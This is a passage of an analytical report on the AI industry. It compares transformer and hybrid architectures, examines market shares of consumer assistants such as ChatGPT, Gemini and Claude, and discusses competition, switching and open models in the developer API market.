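L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The clearest difference was in B, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. Because the exponent is small, even this modest gap means the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to bring the last term down to the same level. Taking all the terms into account, Merrill and colleagues project a saving of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion. These projections are uncertain. For a training run of 10^22 operations, the 95 percent range for the difference in error included a small advantage for the transformer.

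Their largest test supports the hybrid more directly. It compared a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, trained on 6 trillion tokens, with Olmo 3, a very similar transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens. After two further stages of training, the second on long documents, the hybrid scored 70.0 on science questions to Olmo 3's 66.2, but the two were nearly equal on math, at 55.1 and 54.6. On documents of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 to Olmo 3's 70.9. More than half of that gap came from a newer way of adapting the model to long texts, since the hybrid scored 76.9 with Olmo 3's method.

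Today's chips put recurrent layers at a disadvantage, though not always a decisive one. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) explains that state-space layers do less arithmetic for each byte they fetch from memory, so a GPU spends more time waiting for data. State-space layers still beat transformers on long texts, because a transformer's memory traffic grows with the square of the text's length.

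Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in many at once over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. Most use a transformer to fill in the blanks, so they need much the same arithmetic and the same chips.

Companies have already begun to adopt hybrids. Merrill and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Moonshot's Kimi Linear. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models are still transformers, according to its *Gemma 4 31B*, but they are heavily modified. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that one version uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, and that 25 of its 30 layers compare each token only with nearby ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differ from the original transformer.

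Developers can replace attention layers with recurrent ones and keep the rest of the model, much as Google mixed Rust with C++. The transformer therefore seems easier to displace than its dominance suggests, at least by designs that can replace individual layers.

### Large networks trained on a great deal of data

The broader method of training a large neural network on as much data as possible looks less accidental than any one chip or design. Three groups of researchers developed backpropagation independently. Companies have trained capable models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers, recurrent models and hybrids all improved with size and data at statistically indistinguishable rates. If the transformer had never existed, researchers would probably have reached something like today's models with another kind of network, perhaps some years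 later.

But these routes were not independent. The networks in the comparison learned from the same text by the same procedure, on chips that favor matrix multiplication, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the routes had been independent. Hooker points out that the brain learns from far fewer examples, uses about as much power as an electric shaver, and seems to adjust its connections locally rather than by backpropagation. So at least one very different route to intelligence exists, though nobody knows how to engineer it.

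Selection probably explains the broad method, and contingency probably explains much of the timing. Both contributed to the transformer's success, because it outperformed older recurrent networks partly by making such good use of GPUs. This was a real advantage for a company in 2017. Choosing the transformer would count as a mistake only if another design would have done better with chips designed for it, and no one has tested this.

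### What a fair test would cost

A new design needs fast low-level routines before anyone can judge it. Suppose it needs half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same accuracy, but its untuned code uses only 10 percent of a chip's peak speed, while the transformer's uses 40 percent. Training it would then cost twice as much as training the transformer. The new design would look better than the transformer in a comparison at equal numbers of operations, but worse at equal cost.

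A new design also needs working tools and people who know how to use them. When Merrill and colleagues gave their hybrid the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, they reused a recipe developed for the transformer. After the last stage, the hybrid scored 10.2 on a 2025 mathematics contest, against 20.4 for Olmo 3. Its scores also collapsed unless the team turned off two speed features in the software that runs the model. With one of them off, the hybrid generated text at 0.5 to 0.9 times the transformer's speed, though later fixes recovered much of the difference. Merrill and colleagues expect better-suited training data to help, but a less patient team might have concluded that the hybrid was bad at reasoning.

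Even an established model can look broken in the wrong setup. Ríos and colleagues cite a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored from about 0 to 85 percent on a set of hard science questions, depending on which company ran it.

The last expense is a large test run. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid took about 2.6 × 10^23 operations to train. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, that is about 180,000 chip-hours, or $450,000. The paper has 22 authors. If each spent four months on it at $300,000 a year, their time would have cost about $2.2 million, several times as much as the computing. At the same chip prices, a run 400 times as large, closer to the scale of a leading model, would cost about $180 million. Most rivals never get near that scale. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) carefully compared designs at five matched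 compute budgets, the largest of which was 4 × 10^20 operations, less than a six-hundredth of the Olmo run.

The makers of a design that needs new hardware would also have to pay for a chip and keep up with transformers, which better algorithms would improve in the meantime. Hooker doubts that companies will pay for this without an immediate commercial use and calls for sustained public funding.

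Because of these costs, the lack of a clear winner over the transformer is stronger evidence against some kinds of better design than others. Many skilled teams have tried variations that run on existing chips. They found modest improvements, which companies adopted within a few years, so a much better design of this kind would probably have attracted attention by now. Hardly anyone has tested designs that need other chips, or whose advantage appears only at great size, in a way that could have revealed that advantage. A better design of either kind would probably have gone unnoticed.

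The same is true of safety, even for designs that suit today's chips. Merrill and colleagues measured prediction error, accuracy, speed and memory, and write that they did not consider how switching to a hybrid would affect safety. If a new design were equally accurate but much less likely to help with a crime, these measurements would not show that difference. Developers of an AI system whose design is meant to make it safer would therefore also have to pay for safety tests of both their design and the transformer.

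## ChatGPT and the market for consumer assistants

A person can change AI assistants by opening another website, which takes far less effort than moving an AI project off Nvidia's chips. Even so, OpenAI's ChatGPT dominated the consumer market for two years. It opened to the public on November 30, 2022, and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google released its rival, then called Bard and now Gemini, that March, and Anthropic released Claude in July. ChatGPT still received 87 percent of visits to AI assistants' websites at the end of 2024, but its share had fallen to about 53 percent by May 2026.

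ChatGPT kept gaining users, but its rivals grew faster. OpenAI reported 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. According to Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates app use, ChatGPT's mobile app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, sooner after launch than any previous app.

### How to measure the lead

The figures below measure different things. Similarweb estimates website visits from a panel of millions of internet users, data that some websites share, and public information. Its figures for December 2024 and 2025 are from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*, and those for May 2026 are from its own *AI Search Stats 2026*. Sensor Tower counts how many people use each assistant in a month, by app or on the web, and the resulting shares are from Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share,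 Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Comscore measures the prompts, or messages, that Americans send to seven assistants, as Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports. The last row comes from Zou's survey in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026).

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, worldwide | December 2024 | 87.2% | 5.4% | |
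| Website visits, worldwide | December 2025 | 68% | 18.2% | about 2% |
| Website visits, worldwide | May 2026 | about 53% | 27–28% | about 9% |
| Monthly users, worldwide | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Prompts, US | January 2026 | 70% | 17% | |
| Prompts, US | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | |
| Main assistant, US | June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% |

Sensor Tower's shares are easy to misread because they appear to count a person once for each assistant they use. It estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which is evidently the sum of all the assistants' separate audiences. If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 60 of them also use Gemini, ChatGPT's share is 100 out of 160, or 62.5 percent. If the other 40 start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls to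 50 percent, although nobody has stopped using ChatGPT.

In Zou's survey, 86 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month, but many used several assistants, so the figures for all eight add up to 292 percent. Sensor Tower's method would divide 86 by 292, giving ChatGPT a share of only 29 percent, even though 58 percent of respondents relied on it for most of their tasks.

ChatGPT's lead also looks larger in time spent than in number of users. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. If those averages apply to everyone in Sensor Tower's May estimates, ChatGPT has 55 percent of the three assistants' combined users but 71 percent of the time spent on them.

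Sources disagree about when ChatGPT's share fell below half. Tech Newsday, reporting Sensor Tower's data, writes that ChatGPT had a majority until January 2026, but Sensor Tower itself dates the change to March. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT still had 52.7 percent of visits on May 26 by Similarweb's count. Comscore's data show ChatGPT's share of US prompts had fallen to 50 percent by June.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on October 28, 2026, that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Google had reported 950 million in July, far more than the 662 million Sensor Tower estimated for May, so Google and Sensor Tower are probably counting different things. *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT's US traffic had risen 48 percent in a year, but Similarweb describes its worldwide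 visits as roughly flat in the year to May. With flat visits, ChatGPT's share could fall from 76 to 53 percent only if total visits to all assistants grew by more than 40 percent.

### What people use each assistant for

In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. Zou works for Profound, which helps companies track how AI assistants mention them and so has more to sell when people use several assistants, but the survey's main finding, that most people rely on ChatGPT, does little to serve that interest.

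The table shows how many people had used each assistant in the past month and how many used it for most of their tasks. Dividing the second figure by the first shows roughly how often an assistant's users become regular users.

| Assistant | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Main users as a share of all its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
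| Copilot (Microsoft) | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Grok (xAI) | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 6% |

Gemini had nearly as many users as ChatGPT, but far fewer people used it as their main assistant. About four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43 percent relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. That second share was 51 percent among people whose main assistant was Claude and 38 percent among those whose main assistant was Gemini.

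Claude's market position depends heavily on the task. It was the main assistant for 33 percent of people who used AI for coding, compared with 39 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for Gemini. Copilot was about twice as popular for work as for personal tasks, and employers or schools provided 72 percent of its paid plans. A late entrant can evidently do well in one kind of work while remaining small overall, much as gas-cooled reactors have attracted customers who need very hot steam.

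Zou also asked which companies' assistants people trusted. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59 percent put Claude higher. Claude beat Gemini by 66 to 34 percent, and ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60 to 40 percent. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 percent of its users, but for only 41 percent of people who had heard of it without using it. For ChatGPT, the figures were about 78 percent of users and 54 percent of non-users.

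Zou concludes that a challenger has to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini can rely on reputation. But ChatGPT's users also trusted it much more than non-users did, so the difference is smaller than this suggests. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot show whether using an assistant makes people trust it or whether people choose assistants they already trust. If use does create trust, a safer but little-known assistant would have trouble getting credit for its safety until people had tried it.

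### Whether people keep the assistant they start with

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed AI users in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. They collected 388 responses, many of them incomplete. Of the 170 people who fully reported which assistants they had used in the past six months, 82 percent named at least two, and the average was 2.8. This agrees with Zou's finding that about four in five people had tried a second assistant, but it is weaker evidence of how many people rely on more than one.

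ChatGPT was the first AI assistant for 100 of the 139 people who rated it. Those 100 gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 from the 39 who had started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that people's first assistant sets their expectations, and that ChatGPT may become harder to displace as habits form.

This would be state dependence, or habit, but there are other explanations. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it before the survey, leaving mostly satisfied users in the sample. If 50 such people had rated it 2 out of 5 and quit, including them would lower the average for everyone who started with ChatGPT to 3.44 and cut the gap by more than half. People who started with another assistant may also have had lasting tastes that ChatGPT did not suit, and some may have avoided it at first for that reason.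 The survey cannot separate these explanations because the smaller group has only 39 people, all volunteers from communities where most people use AI daily.

Paying ChatGPT users showed mixed loyalty in the same survey. Awan and colleagues asked 69 of them what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. About 44 percent would keep their plan, 22 percent would choose a cheaper one, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 14 percent would stop using AI tools. The researchers call switching costs negligible, but they did not measure what people lose when they switch, such as saved conversations and preferences. Some people also grow attached to a particular model.

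Two changes in 2026 could provide better evidence, because users did not ask for either. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in the year, and Similarweb estimates that about 26 percent of ChatGPT's answers now contain one. On October 9, Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model, removing access to two stronger models. If most free users stay despite getting a worse product, they probably face some difficulty in switching or stay out of habit. If many leave, an early lead protects an assistant less than the size of the lead suggests. Alphabet's billion-user announcement covered the quarter that ended in September, before the restriction.

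### Why Gemini grew

Google credits its models for the Gemini app's growth. In *Q4 earnings call*, his remarks on the last quarter of 2025, chief executive Pichai called the launch of Gemini 3 "a major milestone". Google also said its image generator, Nano Banana, had brought in 23 million new users by September 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). But that was only about 8 percent of the 300 million users the app gained between March and the autumn.

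The timing also suggests that better models were not the whole explanation. The Gemini app grew from 90 million monthly users in October 2024 to over 650 million a year later, a gain of roughly 50 million a month. Most of Gemini's growth came before Google released Gemini 3, the model it credits, in November 2025. The app gained about 33 million users a month over the nine months to mid-2026 and about 17 million a month in the third quarter of 2026, though growth may have slowed partly because fewer people were left to attract. In Awan and colleagues' survey, conducted around October 2025, Gemini's users rated it 3.51 out of 5, below ChatGPT's 3.78, though the difference could be due to chance.

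Google could put Gemini in front of people who had never looked for it, through Android phones, Google Search and its office software. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung every month since January to install Gemini on Samsung's phones. Google could also reach ChatGPT's existing users, since EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95 percent overlap between Google's and ChatGPT's users. Similarweb and Huang attribute much of Gemini's growth to this kind of distribution.

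Distribution alone cannot be enough, though. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows and Office, and Meta put its assistant into apps that billions of people already had. Many people tried each one, but Zou found that only 4.1 percent of people used Copilot as their main assistant and 0.6 percent used Meta AI. Google already had much the same distribution in 2023, when Bard made little impression. Most likely, Google's products got people to try Gemini, and more of them kept using it because the models had improved.

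Newcomers may also have chosen differently from ChatGPT's early users. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, counts each visitor to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude once across 37 countries. The share of the population using them rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026, so more than a third of users in 2026 were new. People aged 35 and over made up 38 percent of visitors in February 2024 and 48 percent two years later. In Zou's survey, Gemini's main users are also older than ChatGPT's, with an average age of 42 compared with 38.

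New users probably explain part of ChatGPT's fall from 87 to 68 percent of visits in 2025, and existing users who added Gemini or moved to it explain the rest. If earlier users had still made 87 percent of their visits to ChatGPT, and newcomers visited assistants just as often, newcomers could account for the whole fall only by making a third of their visits to ChatGPT. That share seems too low, because ChatGPT was the most common main assistant in every age group Zou studied. Newcomers also helped VHS, which overtook Betamax mainly by winning new buyers.

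Claude's growth is harder to attribute to distribution, because Anthropic has no phone system or search engine. Similarweb found that hardly any of Claude's visitors came through advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic*). The share of new users who were still using Claude's website six months later rose from 25 to 45 percent. According to Huang, Claude's share of US users rose from 4.4 to nearly 14 percent in the year to May 2026, helped by a surge in March when some people left ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the US military. An assistant can therefore enter late and grow quickly without being a default, though Claude is still much smaller than Gemini.

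### Default settings and the search case

A default is the option people get unless they change it. The best evidence of its power comes from web search, where Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used such contracts to maintain an illegal monopoly. Bing, the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, handled about 80 percent of searches there, although some people may use Edge because they like Microsoft's products.

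Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested the effect of defaults in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025). When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third preferred to keep it. When they changed users' default to Bing, many never changed it back. A safer AI assistant that few people have heard of may likewise gain more users if people try it for a while than if it is only offered as a choice.

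Mehta announced remedies on September 2, 2025, and extended them to AI assistants to prevent Google from repeating in that market what it had done in search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and it may not require phone makers to install Gemini to get Google's app store. It also has to share some search data with qualified competitors. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. Google may still pay for its products to be the default, but in December 2025 Mehta limited those contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

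The yearly limit may be the part of the remedies that helps a late entrant most. A phone maker that became convinced another assistant was safer would have to wait at most a year to change its default. But the new assistant's maker might have to outbid Google, and the remedies don't stop Google from promoting Gemini in its own search engine and on its own phones.

### Apple's choice of supplier

Apple controls another large default, the Siri assistant on its phones. In December 2024 it began letting Siri pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI an early place on the iPhone. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next AI models, including those for a new version of Siri, on Gemini. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation for its models. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple would pay Google about $1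 billion a year.

OpenAI was on the iPhone first, but that evidently did not secure it the larger role. Apple pays Google for the model, whereas Google pays Apple to be the default search engine. This is some evidence that Apple chose the model for its quality, although price and the companies' long relationship may also have mattered.

A deal like this largely removes the user's switching cost. People talk to Siri, and Apple can replace the model behind it without asking them to install or learn anything. If Apple decided that another model was safer, it could move a large number of people at once, much as browser makers pushed websites toward encryption. Apple's cost of changing suppliers would then matter more than its customers' habits. Market share figures may not show such a change at all. Google's count of Gemini users, for instance, appears to cover only the standalone app.

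### What users would pay for

Apple might choose a model for its safety, but consumers would do so only if they valued that safety or barely noticed what they gave up for it. Zou measured how much they value a related quality, privacy. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored answers. Raising the price by a dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely. Zou compared such effects to estimate what each promise was worth.

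| Promise | Average value per month | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $4.35 |

These amounts probably overstate what people would really pay, because the plans were imaginary and Zou left out the choices in which people wanted neither. Over 80 percent of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent did not know whether their assistant's maker trained on what they wrote. Those who did know used about a third of a privacy tool more on average, even after Zou controlled for their level of concern. Clear information might therefore help a safer assistant, if users could understand what made it safer.

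People would presumably pay less for protections that benefit strangers than for their own privacy. Some safety measures also conflict with what users want. For example, companies use human review to investigate dangerous misuse, but it was the practice people would pay most to avoid. Awan and colleagues also asked people what frustrated them about AI assistants. Of 170 answers, 38 mentioned false information and 26 complained of censorship, including refusals of requests that users considered legitimate. Reducing false answers would please users and make an assistant safer for them. But an assistant that refused dangerous requests more often would give people a reason to choose a rival if it also refused harmless ones.

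## The market for models sold to developers

Companies that build software on a language model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send text to the model and receive an answer. They pay by the token, and changing models can take one line of code. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to hundreds of models through a single API, and a developer there can replace Anthropic's model with Google's by editing the line that names the model.

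```python
model = "anthropic/claude-3.7-sonnet"
model = "google/gemini-2.0-flash"
```

Dubach notes in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that nearly every major supplier accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so switching is often almost as easy without OpenRouter. If an early lead still protects a supplier in this market, the cause must be something other than the work of connecting software to a new supplier.

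### The forecast that the market could tip

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, warned that the market for AI models could tip, leaving one or a few companies with nearly all of it. Their main reason was that training costs a lot before the first sale while each answer costs little to produce, so a supplier with more customers can spread the training cost over more sales. Spending on computing for leading models had also been growing about threefold a year.

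If training costs grow faster than the money available for training, the market can support fewer developers. Suppose customers' payments can fund $10 billion of training a year and a leading model costs $1 billion to train, so the market can support ten developers. If the available money doubles each year while the training cost triples, the market can support only about four developers after two years and about two developers after four years.

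Korinek and Vipra also thought that a leading company could train on its users' conversations, that users tend not to switch, and that the company with the best model could use it to build the next one faster. But they wrote that user data was not the main source of improvement, and that a ChatGPT user gains little when others join. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* summarizes research that likewise found these effects weaker than in social media, although three of its four authors work for an economics consultancy.

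The market was already changing while Korinek and Vipra wrote. Their first draft, from September 2023, described a single leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 AI developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra therefore presented tipping as a risk rather than predicting when it would happen. Usage data from 2025 provide a first test of that risk.

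### Frequent changes at the top

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest data. It combines OpenRouter's published usage figures for 2025 with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for July 2023 to June 2025.

On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 percent in early 2025. Google's rose above 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after releasing its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August. Individual models rose and fell even faster. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of use that month, up from about 30 percent in September. None of them had existed in February. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again report frequent turnover among models and their makers in a 2026 version of the study, which was written for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*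 and uses only the OpenRouter data.

But the group of leaders stayed small. From April to December 2025, the number of companies offering closed models, whose trained parameters the developer keeps private, remained at ten. In many kinds of work, including programming and marketing, use was as concentrated as if two or three companies had shared it equally. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, extends the data to February 2026. Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek together had 87 percent of the tokens in its sample.

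So far, high costs seem to have limited the number of leading suppliers, as Korinek and Vipra feared, but they have not kept any one supplier in the lead. The usage figures are weak evidence of whether a company's best model helps it build the next one faster, because that advantage would appear first in its research.

Grok Code Fast 1 shows how quickly a well-funded latecomer can find customers. xAI partnered with coding apps and subsidized the price, making the model free in one popular app. Within a week, the model had won a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic. The makers of a safer model could reach developers the same way, but they would first have to pay to train a model good enough to compete.

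OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily developers switch, because its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market. Programming accounts for nearly half of its recent use, and many of its customers are young companies.

### Which models replace which

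Azure's customers include more established companies. The share of customers using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent to nearly 50 percent in the two years to mid-2025, but most of these customers still relied on a single model for over 90 percent of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies were mostly experimenting with the other models.

These figures are weak evidence of loyalty to a supplier. Azure's customers mostly used OpenAI models during this period, so a company that used two models may still have had only one supplier. A company can also use one model at a time and replace it every few months.

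*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of the new model grew, while use of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, grew quickly without visibly taking use from any competitor. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7's gains nearly matched Claude 3.5's losses, and that Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced much of Claude 3.7's use.

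Developers evidently change that line of code when they see a reason to, but they often choose another model from the same company. A new version probably works with most of their existing instructions, and their managers have already approved the supplier. They may also prefer that company's models, and the release data cannot separate this preference from switching costs any better than retention figures can.

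These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a release, so they would miss slower movements between suppliers. As with VHS and Gemini, growth can change market shares without anyone switching. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled in six months. If a supplier with a 45 percent share had kept the same customers, and they had used the same number of tokens, its share would have fallen to 15 percent.

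### Why cheap open models have a small share

Any company with enough computing power can host an open-weight model, and in late 2025 at least ten companies hosted each of 14 such models on OpenRouter. Competition among these hosts keeps prices down. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score on an index of eight benchmarks.

Most customers nevertheless paid for closed models. The table compares estimates of open models' share of use on OpenRouter. One comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens.

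| Source | Period | Open models' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | January 2025 | about 25% |
| Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | 45% |
| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | 25% |
| Nagle and Yue | Monthly average | 20% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Late 2025 | about 33% |
| Lisk | August 2025 to February 2026 | 25% |

Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open models' share stayed below 30 percent, which does not match their figure for August. They attribute the later fall to popular closed models from xAI. All these estimates leave out models that people run on their own computers, so open models' share of all use is probably higher.

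Performance explains only part of the gap. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle and Yue found open models scored on average about 90 percent as well as closed ones, and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. Some customers used closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open alternative. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving such customers to better open models would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025.

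That estimate assumes that benchmark scores measure what customers want. A hospital might reasonably pay more for a supplier that promises to protect its data and provides support when something breaks. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they cannot separate such reasons from switching costs, brand loyalty or distrust of foreign models.

Testing a replacement model can also cost far more than connecting to it. As with replacing Nvidia's chips, a small customer may not save enough to justify the expense. If engineers need 40 hours at $100 an hour to check an open model, the testing costs $4,000. A company that saves $900 a month by switching recovers that in about four and a half months, but one that saves $90 a month needs almost four years.

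Lisk estimated how customers respond to price changes. If a typical closed model becomes 10 percent more expensive, use of another closed model rises by about 1.3 percent, while use of an open model rises by less than 0.1 percent. When an open model becomes more expensive, customers likewise switch more to other open models than to closed ones. The estimate is rough, because individual models' prices hardly ever changed and Lisk had to combine models into groups. The statistical model also divided the market only into open and closed models. Still, the estimate suggests that a slightly lower price would draw few customers from closed models to a safer open one.

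Closed suppliers compete mostly by offering better models at similar prices. *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will eventually push the price of using a model toward its cost, which would give suppliers a reason to sell company-wide products that are harder to leave.

### Whether the first model to solve a task keeps its users

Aubakirova and colleagues argue that some developers become attached to a particular model. They grouped each model's users by the month they started and counted how many used it in each later month, including those who had stopped for a while and come back. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. Later groups left much faster.

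Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect, after Cinderella. On their account, some valuable tasks are too hard for every existing model, so developers try each new model until one works. They then build their software around it and have little reason to leave, even after other models catch up. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no such loyal group of users, which the researchers take as a sign that neither was the first to solve an important task.

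However, the researchers had only records such as times, token counts and broad categories, not the text of the requests. They never identified a task that Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to solve. They inferred that such tasks existed from the loyalty the tasks were supposed to explain, so the explanation could fit almost any retention chart.

The people who try a model at launch may also differ from those who come later. Suppose 70 percent of professional users and 10 percent of casual users are still active after five months, whichever month they start. If half of the launch group are professionals, 40 percent of the group will remain. If only 10 percent of a later group are professionals, 16 percent will remain. The charts would show higher retention for the launch group even though the model had locked nobody in.

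The history of the two models makes this more plausible. Claude 4 Sonnet's early use closely matched the decline in use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so many of its first users were probably established Anthropic customers. Contrary to the first-to-solve account, they had just left a model that already worked for them. Fradkin reports that an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available since March 2025, so the June group were not the first to try it. If Aubakirova and colleagues counted the finished version as a new model, the June group would include people who had used the earlier version for months and liked it.

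Chance could produce some unusually loyal groups too. The charts cover at least eight models, so with six monthly groups for each, there would be about 50 groups to choose from. Suppose average retention is 25 percent, and promotions, large customers and other accidents typically move a group up or down by 7 points. The most loyal of 50 such groups would retain about 41 percent of its users on average. A difference between early and late users would explain better than chance why the loyal groups started so early.

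The researchers' employers have an interest in the answer. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, and the paper recommends that investors treat loyal early groups of users as a sign of lasting advantage. OpenRouter's interest is less clear, because it benefits when developers use many models. The retention figures may well be accurate, but researchers with less at stake should test the explanation, preferably by following the same users across models.

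Even the most loyal groups lost about 60 percent of their users in five months. At the same average rate, only about 11 percent would remain after a year, though departures usually slow down. Most of these users could therefore still switch to a later model.

### Roleplay and looser filters

The qualities that attract developers to a model are not always good for safety. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay made up about 52 percent of open models' tokens in a small sample of requests that OpenRouter automatically sorted by subject. Roleplay here includes interactive stories, games, conversations with fictional characters and some sexual content. Programming came second, at 15 to 20 percent.

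Closed models' share of roleplay fell from about 70 percent in May 2025 to 42 percent late in the year, so many roleplay users, or at least much of their new use, went to open models. The study attributes the popularity of open models for roleplay partly to looser content filters. Low prices and the freedom to adapt a model to a character probably matter too, but the study did not measure how much each factor contributes.

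Most roleplay is presumably harmless, and a novelist has a legitimate reason to switch to an unfiltered model if a filter rejects a murder scene. But that model may also help someone with a dangerous request.

Weak lock-in makes this problem harder to solve voluntarily. If one host adds a filter to an open model, customers who dislike the filter can switch to another host of the same model by changing a setting. The filter is likely to last if the customer wants it, as a maker of children's games would, or if a rule requires every host to have one.

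### From Llama to Qwen

Open models also compete as a base for other developers' models. A developer can download one, train it further on examples of legal writing or fictional dialogue, and release the result. Meta's Llama, first released in February 2023, was an early favorite. It was less capable than the leading closed models, and Korinek and Vipra argue that giving it away was the only way for Meta to matter in the market at that point.

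In Fradkin's data, OpenRouter offered about 20 models from other developers with Llama in their names in early 2025, compared with five named after Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Not every model's name indicates which model it was built on, but Llama was clearly the more popular base on the platform.

Qwen then overtook Llama in use. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Qwen models handled 5.59 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and Llama models handled 3.96 trillion, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. DeepSeek models handled more than either, at 14.37 trillion. Token counts only indirectly show which family developers prefer to build on, because a single popular app can account for a large share of them.

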